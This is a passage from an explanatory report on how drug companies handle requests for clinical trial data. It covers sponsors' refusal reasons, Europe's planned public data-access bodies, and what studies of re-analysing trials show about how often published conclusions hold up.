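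The standard reasons are also too brief for a reader to judge a decision. AbbVie refused two projects on how body mass index affects patients' response to upadacitinib, its drug for inflammatory bowel disease. It called one a competitive risk and said the other competed with its publication plan. Nobody outside the company can tell whether either reason was correct when AbbVie gave it.

No refusal appears under the heading for proposals that lack clear scientific merit. Under its charter, Vivli publishes the outcome of every request and the reason for any rejection, so there should be entries under that heading if the panel often rejected weak science. The panel may instead send weak proposals back for revision, or researchers may withdraw them. Each of the 275 entries names a sponsor, and none records outside experts rejecting bad science. The industry originally argued for screening requests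 partly out of concern about bad science.

The log also leaves out people who never applied. A researcher who knows that a company tends to refuse competing projects may choose another topic, and one who expects a long negotiation may not apply. Withdrawn requests are missing from the log as well, and they outnumber denials by about three to one in Vivli's totals.

### Refused re-analyses

Four of the refused projects were plainly meant to re-analyse published trials. Sponsors withheld 18 trials from them in all.

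| Request | Aim, from the project's title | Sponsors' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 6055 | Test whether the conclusions of trials on major platforms can be reproduced | Biogen (1 trial): data not collected. Pfizer (3): data unavailable |
| 7401 | Find out which trials' data are available and re-analyse them | Pfizer (4): no legal authority. Bristol Myers Squibb (4): outside its policy. Daiichi Sankyo (1): ongoing regulatory activities |
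| 10823 | Re-analyse a comparison of two antifungal drugs, voriconazole and amphotericin B | Pfizer (1): legal, contractual or consent terms |
| 11986 | Re-analyse survival results from pivotal cancer trials | Regeneron (2): outside its policy. Bristol Myers Squibb (2): ongoing regulatory activities |

No sponsor cited competition or its own publication plans. Re-analyses also don't seem to be over-represented among the refusals, so the log gives no evidence that sponsors single out people who want to check their work. In Navar's count of early projects, 4.4% aimed to validate a trial's main result. If the same share held at Vivli and sponsors refused all kinds of project equally often, about ten of the 240 refused requests would be re-analyses. This comparison is loose because Navar's team read full analysis plans, while the log gives only titles, which may not mention a plan to check a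 result.

Biogen refused request 6055, from a team that wanted to repeat a trial's main analysis, on the grounds that the data had not been collected. This is puzzling, since the trial must have collected the data for its own main analysis. The team may have wanted another variable, or Biogen may have chosen the wrong category for the refusal, but the log includes no explanation.

Refusals over regulatory activities have a clearer downside, because they can keep outsiders from checking a trial while regulators are still deciding what to do about the drug, which is when an error would matter most. The regulators may be checking the data themselves, but other scientists can't contribute until later.

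Even a well-founded refusal can distort a study of many trials. The team behind request 6055 completed its study with only the trials it could get. Such a study measures how well results hold up among trials that sponsors were able and willing to share. The bias may be small if the missing trials are just old or jointly owned, but if companies are slower to release trials with messy records or awkward findings, the released trials will look more reliable than the rest.

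Two of the refused requests in the log involved other kinds of checking. AbbVie refused request 9856, citing competitive risk. It was meant to confirm an earlier analysis of patients on AbbVie's drug adalimumab, using a separate dataset. Boehringer Ingelheim refused request 7400 as outside its policy. That project would have measured the risk of re-identifying patients in anonymised trial data, which is one of the main reasons for restricting access.

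Gatekeepers sometimes object to the proposed method. For a study led by Ashley Hopkins of Flinders University in Australia, the team could not get data from 21 trials, or 23% of those it had selected. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the reasons included "concerns about the proposed statistical analyses". Such an objection may be sound, since a poor method can produce a false alarm. But researchers often re-analyse a trial because they disagree with the sponsor's statistics. If the sponsor can refuse on those grounds, it can settle the disagreement by preventing the re-analysis.

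### Whether sponsors need a veto

One argument for letting the sponsor veto requests is that some applicants may want the data for commercial or legal purposes. The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015) lists competing companies, lawyers looking for evidence and consultants who work for investors among the possible recipients. A rival could use another company's patient records to plan a better trial of its own drug without paying for the research. A panel of statisticians and ethicists might miss the commercial purpose of a scientifically sound proposal, whereas the sponsor knows its competitors well.

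Sponsors can also argue that a data-use agreement does little to protect them once a competitor has seen the results. The agreement may forbid commercial use, but the competitor can't forget what it has learned, and misuse would be hard to prove. Because sharing is voluntary, a company that can't protect itself may put fewer trials on the platform. On this view, a rare veto is worth accepting in return for a larger collection.

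Much of this protection is possible without giving the sponsor the final say. CSDR's panel already considers conflicts of interest and could weigh a sponsor's objection along with the applicant's reply. YODA's experience suggests that companies can accept this. Johnson & Johnson stopped deciding on requests for its listed trials in 2014 and stayed with YODA, and its representatives told the Future of Privacy Forum that none of the predicted worst cases had happened. They partly credited the safeguards, so their experience supports careful screening but not a company veto.

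CSDR's own figures support the same conclusion. Sponsors stopped only two of 757 proposals over conflicts of interest or competition, which suggests they would lose little by letting the panel decide such cases. However, the veto might also keep rivals from applying, and the figures can't rule that out.

The bigger problem is that "competitive risk", read broadly, would let a company refuse any check that might hurt sales. An analysis that finds a drug less effective than its maker claimed will help the maker's competitors, even if the analysts have no connection with them. The log doesn't record this objection against any of the four refused re-analyses, but the rule permits it. Publishing the reasons for a refusal helps, but it doesn't give the applicant an independent decision. A better rule would let the panel hear the sponsor's evidence and decide.

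### A public gatekeeper in Europe

The European Union plans to take the decision away from sponsors. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space came into force in March 2025 and requires each member state to set up a health data access body. These public bodies will decide who may reuse health data for research and other permitted purposes. Once a body issues a permit, whoever holds the data must supply it, even a company that is planning a paper on the same question.

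As adopted, the regulation opens most kinds of health data to such requests from March 2029, but clinical trial data only from March 2031. It covers trials that fall under EU law, so data from a trial conducted entirely in the United States would probably remain available only through the sponsor or a voluntary platform.

Companies will still be able to tell the access body that the data contain trade secrets or intellectual property, and the body will then decide what safeguards to impose. If no safeguard can deal with a serious risk, it must refuse access. This resembles the veto for competitive risk, except that the access body, a public authority, makes the decision. It will still depend partly on the company's account of what is secret, and may lack the expertise to challenge that account.

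The European rules also let companies apply for data to develop products, which the voluntary platforms generally forbid. Sponsors therefore have more reason to object on trade-secret grounds than they do on a platform that admits only non-commercial research. Some of the disputes that Vivli's log now records only with a standard phrase could go to regulators and courts.

The existing brokers are preparing for the change. Vivli has set up a separate European nonprofit to help data holders meet the new requirements. Nobody will know until 2031 how access bodies handle a request to re-analyse a company's trial. They could be slow or overly cautious, and a legal right to apply is of little use if decisions take years. Their advantage is that any refusal would come from an authority accountable to the public rather than to the company whose results are in question.

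## Re-analyses of trials chosen in advance

The share of trial results that re-analysis confirms depends heavily on who picks the trials. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 published trials reached conclusions that their own data don't support. Critics re-analyse 20 trials that they already distrust and contradict ten of them. Journals publish all ten contradictions but only three of the ten confirmations. Anyone reading the published re-analyses would conclude that ten in 13 trials reach unsupported conclusions, when the true figure is one in 20.

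Researchers can avoid this distortion by choosing trials according to a rule, before anyone knows the results of the re-analyses, and then reporting every result. A random sample of 60 from those 1,000 trials would contain about three bad ones, and readers would also learn about the other 57. *Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) found no contradicted conclusions among trials chosen by rule, whereas 35% of the re-analyses in an earlier collection of published re-analyses had changed the conclusion.

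Florian Naudet, a researcher at the University of Rennes in France, worked on all four of the main studies of this kind. His group had no obvious reason to favour sponsors, but the evidence rests largely on one group's methods and judgement.

### Trials in journals that ask for data

The BMJ and PLOS Medicine require clinical trial authors to share their data as a condition of publication. Naudet's team included all 37 eligible trials submitted under these policies and published by late 2016. The team expected more than 80% of the authors to comply.

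Authors supplied data for 19 trials, and the files for 17 (46% of the full sample) were complete and clear enough to use. Of the other authors, nine never replied or stopped replying after agreeing to share, and six refused. One research group asked for £607 to prepare the data from two trials, which Naudet's team declined to pay because others had done the same work for free. Another was still discussing terms when the team stopped collecting data after seven months. Authors who shared their data took a median of four days to do so.

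Naudet's team repeated each trial's main analysis as the article described it, so these are reproductions in the strict sense. Fourteen of the 17 matched fully. In a trial of a brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide, the original code counted repeated attempts by the same patient as separate cases, although the article described a method that counts only the first. Correcting this barely changed the result. In a trial of electrical brain stimulation for back pain, the numbers differed slightly and one analysis included one more patient than the article reported. The article on the last trial didn't explain how the results were adjusted, and its authors didn't answer when asked. Naudet's team reached the same conclusions as the original articles in all 16 trials it could compare.

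These trials differ from those on the company platforms. Of the 37, 26 had no industry funding, and authors who submit to a journal with a sharing rule know that outsiders may ask for their data. Naudet and colleagues also point out that authors who trust their results may be more willing to share their data. Even after receiving the data, the team had to ask the authors for more information about six of the 17 trials.

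A weaker rule produced far less data. Since July 2018, a group of leading medical journals has required authors to state whether they will share a trial's data, but not to share it. For *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) requested data from 65 trials published before the rule and 65 after it, all in the ten leading surgical journals. They received data from two trials in each group, or four of 130 (3%), and reproduced the main result of all four.

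After the rule, 11 of the 65 articles included a statement about sharing, compared with none before. Six of these statements said the data were not available. The other five said the data were available on request, but Bergeat's team could not reach any of their authors.

### Trials behind European drug approvals

Company trials matter most when a regulator relies on them to approve a drug. Unlike the FDA, the EMA does not repeat the company's analyses, so there is one fewer chance to catch an error in the calculations. In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022), Siebert, Gaba and colleagues set out to measure how often re-analysis reproduces the results of these trials.

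The team listed all 292 trials that the EMA had treated as main studies for new medicines approved between January 2017 and December 2019, and drew 62 at random. A journal had reviewed their protocol and agreed in December 2019 to publish the study whatever the results, so neither the team nor the editors could withhold it because the findings were uninteresting.

Jeanne Gaba requested the data and assembled a file for each trial containing the patient-level data and the protocol with its dated amendments. Maximilian Siebert then analysed the data without seeing the journal article, the clinical study report, or the company's analysis plan and code. He wrote his own analysis plan from the protocol and registered it. For double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor staff know who is getting which treatment, he used the last version of the protocol from before the sponsor learned the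 group assignments. For other trials, he used the first version, because the sponsor could have changed the main outcome after seeing how patients were doing.

Gaba and Naudet compared Siebert's results with the published ones. If they thought the conclusions differed, Siebert received the company's analysis plan, corrected any differences between it and his own, and ran the analysis again. If the disagreement remained, a senior statistician would do a separate analysis.

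This is a harder test than reproduction because Siebert had to make choices that the protocol left open, such as which patients to include. A result that depended on an unusual choice by the company therefore had a fair chance of failing the test.

The team received data for ten of the 62 trials, after a median wait of 253 days. The ten trials had 23 main outcomes between them, and Siebert's analyses supported the published conclusion on every one. The team classed 16 outcomes as reproduced directly and seven as reproduced after the extra verification step. It found no case of a sponsor switching the main outcome.

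"Reproduced" here means that the conclusion was the same, although some of the numbers were noticeably different. The team expressed effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients vary, and examined any gap larger than 0.10, which occurred for four outcomes. In a trial of whether the antidepressant esketamine prevents relapse, the published effect was 0.45 and Siebert's was 0.57. For three measures of blood sugar in trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the gaps ranged from 0.13 to 0.23. Gaba and Naudet accepted all four because the drugs still had a clear benefit. The semaglutide trials' sponsor, Novo Nordisk, said that anonymisation made an exact match impossible even with its own code.

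That standard is sensible for deciding whether a drug works, but looser than a researcher would want for comparing the size of its benefit with a rival drug's. Under a stricter rule, the same evidence can count as a failure. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open science, describes a study by Hardwicke and colleagues of 35 articles with reusable data. In 13 of them, at least one number could not be reproduced even with the authors' help, although 95% of all the numbers matched to within 10%.

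Siebert's blinding was also incomplete. He knew that each trial had supported a successful application, so he could guess that most had favourable results, and all but one did. Such an expectation could influence a choice between two reasonable methods.

The exception was a trial of two doses of esketamine in people whose depression had not responded to other drugs. Each extra comparison in a trial raises the risk of a false positive, so the protocol allowed a test of the lower dose only if the higher dose beat placebo, which it didn't. The article said that the lower dose "could not be formally tested" but still gave its apparent benefit with a p-value of 0.027, which would normally count as statistically significant. It concluded that the trial provided "supportive evidence" for the drug. Siebert and colleagues called this spin, meaning a presentation that makes a treatment look better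 than the results warrant. The calculations were sound, and the team found the problem by comparing the article with the protocol.

### What happened to the other 52 trials

Siebert and colleagues counted the 52 trials without data as not reproducible, which gave a headline reproducibility rate of 16%. This rate measures how often an outsider could confirm a result, but it is easy to misread as the share of trials whose results were right. The team's conference abstract, *Data Sharing and Reanalysis for Main Studies*, states more carefully that those 52 trials could not be assessed.

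Sponsors replied about 48 of the 52 trials, and 40 of the trials belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy, so neither silence nor a lack of formal commitments was the main problem. The most common reason, given for 13 trials, was that a follow-up study of the same patients was still running. Sponsors cited confidentiality for nine trials and patients' privacy for only one. A company may have good grounds for waiting until a follow-up ends, but doctors were already prescribing these drugs while outsiders waited to check the evidence.

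One request failed after months of work. The researchers wanted data from a trial that Pfizer had acquired from its original owner. Vivli told them that Pfizer did not have the data and sent them to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights over it. Once the team had sorted out the ownership, Pfizer refused the request, saying the proposal lacked scientific merit. Independent reviewers had already approved the protocol for publication, and other sponsors had accepted the same project. Vivli's refusal log has no entry under scientific merit, so Vivli either recorded this decision under another reason or left it out.

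Some of the delay was not the sponsors' fault. The Rennes hospital's own lawyers took a long time over the contracts. Three trials were missing from YODA when the team asked for them in May 2020. YODA told the team in March 2021 that they had become available, and the data arrived that October.

The data that arrived had gaps. The team had to ask for further information on five of the ten trials, and three came without a guide to the variables. In two semaglutide trials, the sponsor, Novo Nordisk, had deleted patients' body weight during anonymisation. Weight was the most important secondary outcome, and the protocol included it in the same ordered series of tests as the main outcome. The team had planned to check the weight results, but dropped the check after Novo Nordisk replied that weight was not strictly a main outcome. The deletion may have protected patients, but it also prevented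 outsiders from checking a prominent claim about the drug.

Missing documents can also produce false alarms. The esketamine relapse trial included both randomised and non-randomised patients. Without a clear list of which were which, Siebert counted 303 randomised patients, while the article reported 297. Janssen, the sponsor, sent the list two months after the team asked for it, and it showed that he had included six people by mistake. In a trial of the multiple sclerosis drug cladribine, he counted 434 patients instead of 433 because one person had been screened twice and anonymisation had hidden the link. The explanation was in a guide for reviewers that the team had not received. Neither discrepancy affected a conclusion, but both could have looked like the sponsors' errors if the companies had not helped to explain them.

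### The unfinished study of platform trials

The same group planned a companion study of trials already listed on the sharing platforms, where access should have been easier. Naudet's *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research* describes a random sample of 62 late-stage trials from CSDR, Vivli and YODA, with different people again collecting and analysing the data. The team expected re-analysis to confirm the results of more than 90% of the trials. When Siebert and colleagues published the approval study in 2022, they had agreements covering 90% of the sample.

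An agreement turned out to be a long way from a finished re-analysis. The team re-analysed 21 trials before it stopped.

| Platform | Trials in the sample | Re-analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Vivli | 33 | 15 |
| YODA | 6 | 6 |
| CSDR | 22 | 0 |
| Total given for the study | 62 | 21 |

The three platforms' samples add up to 61, and Naudet doesn't account for the remaining trial. He blames the stoppage on slow peer review of the protocol and on delays in signing contracts, which the pandemic made worse. Vivli records that he withdrew the project on 15 January and 16 February 2024. There are probably two dates because the project covered two requests. One of these was request 6055, for which Biogen and Pfizer had refused to supply four trials. He was looking for money to finish the work.

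Re-analysts reached the published conclusion in 18 (86%) of the 21 re-analysed trials. The other three are the only failures in the four studies, and they are provisional. The protocol requires a second statistician to independently re-analyse any trial that the first could not reproduce, but nobody had done this when the project stopped. Naudet expects the success rate to rise, and it can hardly fall, because the second statistician re-analyses only the failures. Checking only failures favours the sponsors slightly, but a mistaken re-analysis is much more likely to miss the published conclusion than to reach it by accident.

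### How much the missing trials could change the answer

Because the samples were chosen in advance, we can calculate the lowest and highest success rates that the missing data allow. The rate is lowest if every trial without a completed comparison would have failed, and highest if all of them would have held up.

In the approval study, ten trials held up and the other 52 are unknown, so the share of the sample that would hold up is between 10 of 62 (16%) and 62 of 62 (100%). In the platform study, 18 held up, three failed provisionally and 41 are unknown. The share there is between 18 of 62 (29%) and 59 of 62 (95%), or up to 100% if the second statistician clears all three failures.

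| Study | Trials chosen | Conclusion confirmed | Conclusion not confirmed | Unknown | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues, two general journals | 37 | 16 | 0 | 21 | 43% to 100% |
| Bergeat and colleagues, surgical journals | 130 | 4 | 0 | 126 | 3% to 100% |
| Siebert and colleagues, European approvals | 62 | 10 | 0 | 52 | 16% to 100% |
| Naudet, platform trials | 62 | 18 | 3 (provisional) | 41 | 29% to 95% |

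The bottom of each range is hard to believe because it would require every unavailable trial to be wrong when nearly every available one was right. Many of the sponsors' reasons, such as a follow-up study still in progress, have no obvious connection with the quality of the statistics. But the top of the range is doubtful too, because a sponsor that knew of a problem would have a strong reason to delay. If four in five of the 52 missing approval trials would have held up, the rate for the whole sample would be 83%, and if only half would have, it would be 58%. We can't tell from the ten successes which figure is closer to the truth.

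Chance adds a separate uncertainty, even for trials whose sponsors share their data. A sample of ten can easily miss a fairly common fault, so ten successes out of ten are not conclusive. If each trial independently has the same probability of holding up, the chance that all ten do is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| True share of trials that hold up | Chance of ten successes in ten |
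|---|---|
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 69% | 2.4% |

Statisticians usually rule out a true success rate only if it would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time. A rate of just over 69% would produce ten straight successes 2.5% of the time, so the ten trials are compatible with almost a third of shared trials failing.

The team predicted before it began that more than 95% of the trials with data would hold up. Establishing that would have required 72 successes in a row, more than the number of trials in its sample. The calculation also treats the ten trials as independent, which they aren't. Three tested esketamine for Janssen and another three came from Novo Nordisk. If a company's statisticians are careful in one trial, they are probably careful in the next, so ten trials from six sponsors provide less information than ten trials from ten sponsors.

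Together, the finished studies of the two sets of journals and the European approvals include 30 trials in which outsiders could compare conclusions, and they confirmed all 30. By the same convention, that rules out a true confirmation rate below about 88%. The pooled figure mixes company and academic trials, and some re-analysts followed the published method while Siebert did not. For trials whose data outsiders can get, it is good evidence that repeating the analysis seldom overturns the main result.

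No finished study seems to have repeated the approval study on a larger sample. Newer projects mostly test ways to make research easier to reproduce. Dewi, Rethlefsen and colleagues, in *Use of an Open Science Checklist and Reproducibility of Findings*, describe an experiment at The BMJ and its sister journal BMJ Open. By April 2025 they had randomly assigned 403 submitted manuscripts to ordinary peer review or to review with an added checklist on sharing data, code and other materials. Assessors then try to obtain each paper's main result from the authors' data and code. If the data or code are missing, they stop without contacting the authors. In planning the experiment, the team assumed that assessors would succeed for half of the papers under ordinary review and 70% of those reviewed with the checklist. Caquelin, Heyard and colleagues, in *Testing Computational Reproducibility Review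 in Editorial Workflows of Academic Journals*, are running a similar experiment, in which the journals check the calculations before publication.

Such experiments are needed because there is little evidence on whether data-sharing rules make results more reliable. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review, found only one study that examined whether a data-sharing policy affects how often re-analysts reach the same conclusions.

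*Prevalence of Reproducible Health Sciences Research*, by Bobrovitz, Ware and colleagues, pooled 177 studies and estimated that only 36% of health research is reproducible. Its broad definition covers whether a paper describes its methods fully enough for someone to repeat them and whether a new study finds the same thing, and it includes laboratory research. Only five of the 177 studies tested whether a re-analyst would draw the same conclusion, so the estimate doesn't conflict with 30 confirmations in 30.

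### Two reproductions in detail

Large samples show how often results hold up but reveal little about the problems re-analysts run into. Two reproductions of single trials describe some of those problems. Neither team chose its trial because it suspected an error.

Gay, Baldridge and Huffman (2017), in *Feasibility, Process, and Outcomes of Cardiovascular Clinical Trial Data Sharing*, reproduced SMART-AF, the only heart trial then available through YODA. The trial recruited 172 participants at 21 sites to test a catheter that treats atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by destroying small areas of heart tissue. A sensor in the catheter shows the surgeon how hard the tip is pressing.

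The reproduction took 11 months from the first proposal to the final analysis, even though YODA supplied the datasets, a guide to the variables and the analysis plan. In an interview, *Cardiovascular Study Demonstrates Clinical Trial Data Sharing Is Feasible* (2017), Hawkins Gay said that 74.0% of patients were free of abnormal rhythms after a year in one analysis and 76.4% in the other. The analyses differed more on what he called the success rate, which he said was 65.8% in the original and 75.6% in the reproduction.

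Gay's team could not reproduce the published analyses of how the contact force of the catheter's tip related to patients' results, because it couldn't find some of the necessary data in the files. An outsider could confirm that most patients did well after the procedure, but not the findings about the force sensor, the feature that set this catheter apart. Gay recommended that sponsors share their statistical code and let researchers download data directly.

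In the other reproduction, Burgwinkel and colleagues gave five student teams the data from a German rectal cancer trial. The trial tested whether adding the drug oxaliplatin to standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy kept patients alive and free of disease for longer. Three teams fully reproduced the main comparison, and a fourth did so in part. The fifth used a different programming language, Python, which had no equivalent of the original statistical test, and reached broadly the same conclusion by a related method.

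With five teams, the organisers could tell the analysts' mistakes from the trial's. One team left out the last year of data from its survival curves. Another chose the wrong variables when counting the patients who had followed the protocol, and a third got different results for some subgroups because of how it had grouped patients. Other teams got the published figures from the same file, so the organisers could attribute these differences to the teams. None of the teams could reproduce the median age in the comparison group, which suggests a problem in the article or in the shared data.

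A lone re-analyst has no such comparison, which is a good reason to treat the three failures in the platform study as unresolved and to have a second person repeat the work before accusing a sponsor of an error.

Some teams also tested whether the result depended on the choice of method. Two tried several versions of the survival model, including different ways of allowing for differences between hospitals, and got very similar estimates of the treatment's effect. Another filled in missing scan results with statistical estimates to see whether the gaps mattered. These checks are more informative than an exact match would be, because they show that the conclusion doesn't depend on one debatable decision.

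Even so, the teams couldn't reproduce the exact p-value, because the original test used random numbers and the authors had not recorded the starting value needed to regenerate them. The article's link to the protocol and code was dead, and the teams found the protocol on another website only during the final week. The protocol showed that the article had inaccurately described how the trial's size was calculated. The organisers had the code but withheld it from the students for teaching purposes, so a professional team with full access might have finished sooner.

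### Errors that a reproduction cannot find

A badly designed trial can still reproduce perfectly. One of the four surgical trials that Bergeat and colleagues reproduced had no outcome data for 115 of its 203 patients. The original analysis used only the other 88, and Bergeat's team got the same answer by analysing those 88 again. As in the migraine example, leaving patients out could have changed the result, and repeating the calculation can't show whether it did.

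SMART-AF and three of the ten European approval trials had no comparison group, which causes a similar problem. Re-analysts can confirm how many patients in such a trial improved, but they can't tell from the data how many would have improved without the treatment.

Comparing the article with earlier documents can expose some faults that the data don't show. Bergeat's team found that one surgical trial's public registration listed an outcome to be measured at 21 days, while the article reported it at the time of rehabilitation. Checks like this require a dated record of what the investigators originally planned, but no patient-level data.

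The four studies also focused on main outcomes, which sponsors and regulators examine most closely. Results for side effects and secondary outcomes could be less reliable. Investigators often have to decide how to classify a symptom, and reclassifying it can remove a harm from the totals. Naudet and colleagues worked mostly from cleaned data, in which someone had already made those decisions, and they acknowledge that this left little room for a different conclusion. They contrast their work with the re-analysis of the paroxetine trial, which used the original case report forms.

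False source data are harder still to detect. If a clinic invents ten patients, every re-analyst who follows the protocol will count them. Burgwinkel and colleagues note that anyone who reuses trial data assumes that the clinics recorded them accurately. In company trials, the sponsor monitors the clinics and regulators can audit them, whereas academic investigators generally have to monitor themselves. An outside researcher working from anonymised files might notice suspicious patterns, such as too many identical blood pressure readings, but only someone with access to the clinic's records can establish whether the patients existed.

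## Published re-analyses and why they disagree more often

When researchers choose trials by a rule and can get the data, re-analysis nearly always reaches the same conclusions as the original. Re-analyses published in medical journals disagree with the original far more often.

Ebrahim, Ioannidis and colleagues (2014), in *Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data*, searched MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical articles, for every re-analysis of a randomised trial published by 9 March 2014. They included only papers that used patient-level data to test the same hypothesis as the original trial, and they excluded meta-analyses.

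The search produced 2,948 candidates, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Conclusions can change following reanalysis of randomized clinical trial data*. The team read 226 papers in full and found 37 re-analyses. *Re-analysis of clinical trial data can change conclusions, say researchers* (Conger, 2014) describes these as the yield of more than three decades of research. Thirteen of the 37 (35%) led to a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat, or how many. With so few re-analyses, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

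### What the re-analyses changed

| Conclusion about treatment | Re-analyses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 24 | 65% |
| Treat more patients | 9 | 24% |
| Treat different patients | 3 | 8% |
| Treat fewer patients | 1 | 3% |

Of the 37 re-analyses, 13 (35%) changed the trial's conclusion. Nine of these favoured wider use of the treatment, three pointed to different patients, and one found that doctors should treat fewer people. Even if all three that pointed to different patients had also exposed an exaggeration, only four of the 37 (11%) would have shown that a trial's authors had oversold a treatment.

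At least three of the 13 re-analyses that reached a new conclusion did so without a recorded change in the direction, size or statistical significance of the treatment's effect. Four re-analyses reversed the effect's direction, two changed its size, and four changed whether it was statistically significant, so these changes account for at most ten of the 13.

Of the 37 re-analyses, 32 shared at least one author with the original paper, and only five came from entirely independent authors. Two of the five independent teams used public data, two got the data by asking for it, and Ebrahim and colleagues couldn't establish how the fifth got its data. The 35% therefore mostly reflects investigators revising their own work. They know the data better than anyone, but they may also welcome a finding that more patients should get a treatment they helped to develop.

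Five independent re-analyses are too few to show whether outsiders disagree more or less often than insiders. 2 Minute Medicine reports an odds ratio of 0.3 for the comparison, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 2.11. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the interval is consistent with a large difference in one direction or a moderate one in the other.

### Where the disagreements came from

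Re-analysts most often changed the statistical methods, in 18 of the 37 re-analyses. In 12, they defined or measured the outcome differently. Some may have done both, so between 18 and 30 re-analyses changed at least one. These counts include re-analyses that agreed with the original, so they don't show what caused the 13 changed conclusions.

Conger describes a trial of sclerotherapy whose conclusions changed with the statistical model. In this treatment, doctors inject swollen veins in the gullet with chemicals that make the blood clot. The original authors concluded that it reduced deaths but did not prevent further bleeding. The re-analysts used a different model of risk and concluded the opposite on both points. Their results implied that doctors should offer the treatment to patients whose bleeding has returned, and not to those at the highest risk of death.

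In another case, re-analysts reached a different conclusion because medical practice had changed. The trial compared two dosing schedules for a drug that helps people with anaemia make red blood cells. The re-analysts applied a newer threshold for how low a patient's haemoglobin should be before treatment starts. The first team had made no mistake by the standards of its time.

Some re-analysts did find errors, such as patients whom the original team should have excluded, though Conger doesn't say how many. A change of method doesn't necessarily mean the first team made a mistake, and sometimes it is an improvement. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a cancer trial in which re-analysts adjusted for patients switching treatments. If patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug, the standard analysis still counts them in their original group, which can hide some of the drug's benefit.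 Correcting for this could lead re-analysts to recommend treating more patients, although it is unclear how many of the nine arose that way.

### How strong the publication filter would have to be

John Ioannidis, senior author on the 2014 survey, told Conger that the high rate of disagreement "may be partly an artifact", because confirmations are so hard to publish.

If 10% of all re-analyses disagree with the original, a disagreement must be about 4.8 times as likely as a confirmation to be published for disagreements to make up 35% of published re-analyses. Suppose researchers carry out 1,000 re-analyses, of which 100 disagree with the original and 900 confirm it. If journals publish one in ten of the confirmations, that makes 90. They must then publish about 48 of the 100 disagreements, because 48 is 35% of the resulting total of 138.

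If a share *p* of all re-analyses disagree and a share *s* of the published ones do, then disagreeing re-analyses must be published at *s*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *s*)] times the rate of agreeing ones. This ratio depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows.

| Share of all re-analyses that disagree | How many times as readily disagreements must reach print to make up 35% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
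| 15% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 2.2 |
| 26% | 1.5 |

The ratio covers every step from finishing the calculation to publication. If re-analysts wrote up disagreements twice as often as confirmations, and journals then accepted them 2.4 times as often, the combined ratio would be 4.8, even though neither preference would look extreme on its own.

A filter this strong would also leave many confirmations unpublished. If only 10% of re-analyses disagreed with the original, the 13 published disagreements would imply at least 130 re-analyses, at least 117 of which agreed. Ebrahim and colleagues found 24 that agreed, so at least 93 more would have to be unpublished. Outsiders probably didn't produce that many, because they rarely try to check a trial. Hollis, Fletcher and colleagues (2016), in *Best practice for analysis of shared clinical trial data*, report that a trials unit of Britain's Medical Research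 Council logged 103 data-sharing activities from 2012 to 2014, and none aimed to repeat the original analysis. But investigators can re-analyze their own trials without asking anyone, and they have nothing to publish if the answer stays the same.

The only experiment on this preference comes from political science and concerns replications rather than re-analyses. Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020), in *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*, gave American political science professors descriptions of studies and used their responses to estimate several publication biases. They found a "gotcha bias", a preference for publishing replications that contradict the first study, but it was notably smaller than the preference for statistically significant results. This is only weak evidence against a very large ratio, because professors responding to descriptions may behave differently from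 medical editors handling real papers.

### What changing the method does

Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of re-analysts also differed in how closely they followed the original methods. Those who worked on trials chosen in advance mostly followed the published method or, in Siebert's case, the protocol. Around half of the published re-analysts, and possibly more, changed the method.

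*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) comes close to isolating the effect of letting analysts choose their own methods. The team drew a random sample of 100 published studies and took one claim from each. At least five analysts per study received the original data and article, and each tested the claim in the way they thought best. An earlier project had tried to reproduce 91 of the 100 results by the original method, and the team kept only those that passed, so errors in the original calculations can explain little of the disagreement. Publication bias can't explain it either, because the team counted the analyses regardless of their results.

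Of the 504 re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. The analysts unanimously agreed with the original conclusion on only 34 of the 100 claims. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly disagreed about as often as the rest, so incompetence is not an obvious explanation.

If the disagreement rate were 26%, a small publication bias would be enough to raise the published rate to 35%. Disagreements would only have to be 1.5 times as likely as confirmations to be published, as the last row of the table shows.

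The rate for clinical trials is probably lower than 26%, because a trial's protocol names the outcome and the date of measurement, while a social scientist's claim is often worded loosely enough to test in many ways. Within the sample, re-analysts reached the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often for experiments than for observational studies. The changed conclusions also differ in direction. Most of those in Ebrahim's collection favoured more treatment, whereas those in the sample could only be weaker or opposite, because every original claim had been statistically significant.

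Both explanations are probably partly right. If free choice of method makes 15% to 20% of trial re-analyses disagree, disagreements need to be only two or three times as likely to be published as confirmations to explain the published rate. That is more plausible than a ratio of 4.8, and it fits the finding that re-analysts who kept to the original plan almost always confirmed the original result. Nobody has yet given a random sample of trials to several analysts with a free choice of method, which would test this directly.

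### How far to trust the re-analysts

A re-analyst nearly always knows the trial's published result before starting. Hollis and colleagues, most of whom worked for drug companies, argue that any analysis of shared data is therefore exploratory and can't confirm a finding the way the planned analysis can. The re-analyst may even know how many patients dropped out of each group, and so could guess which way of handling missing data would help or hurt the drug.

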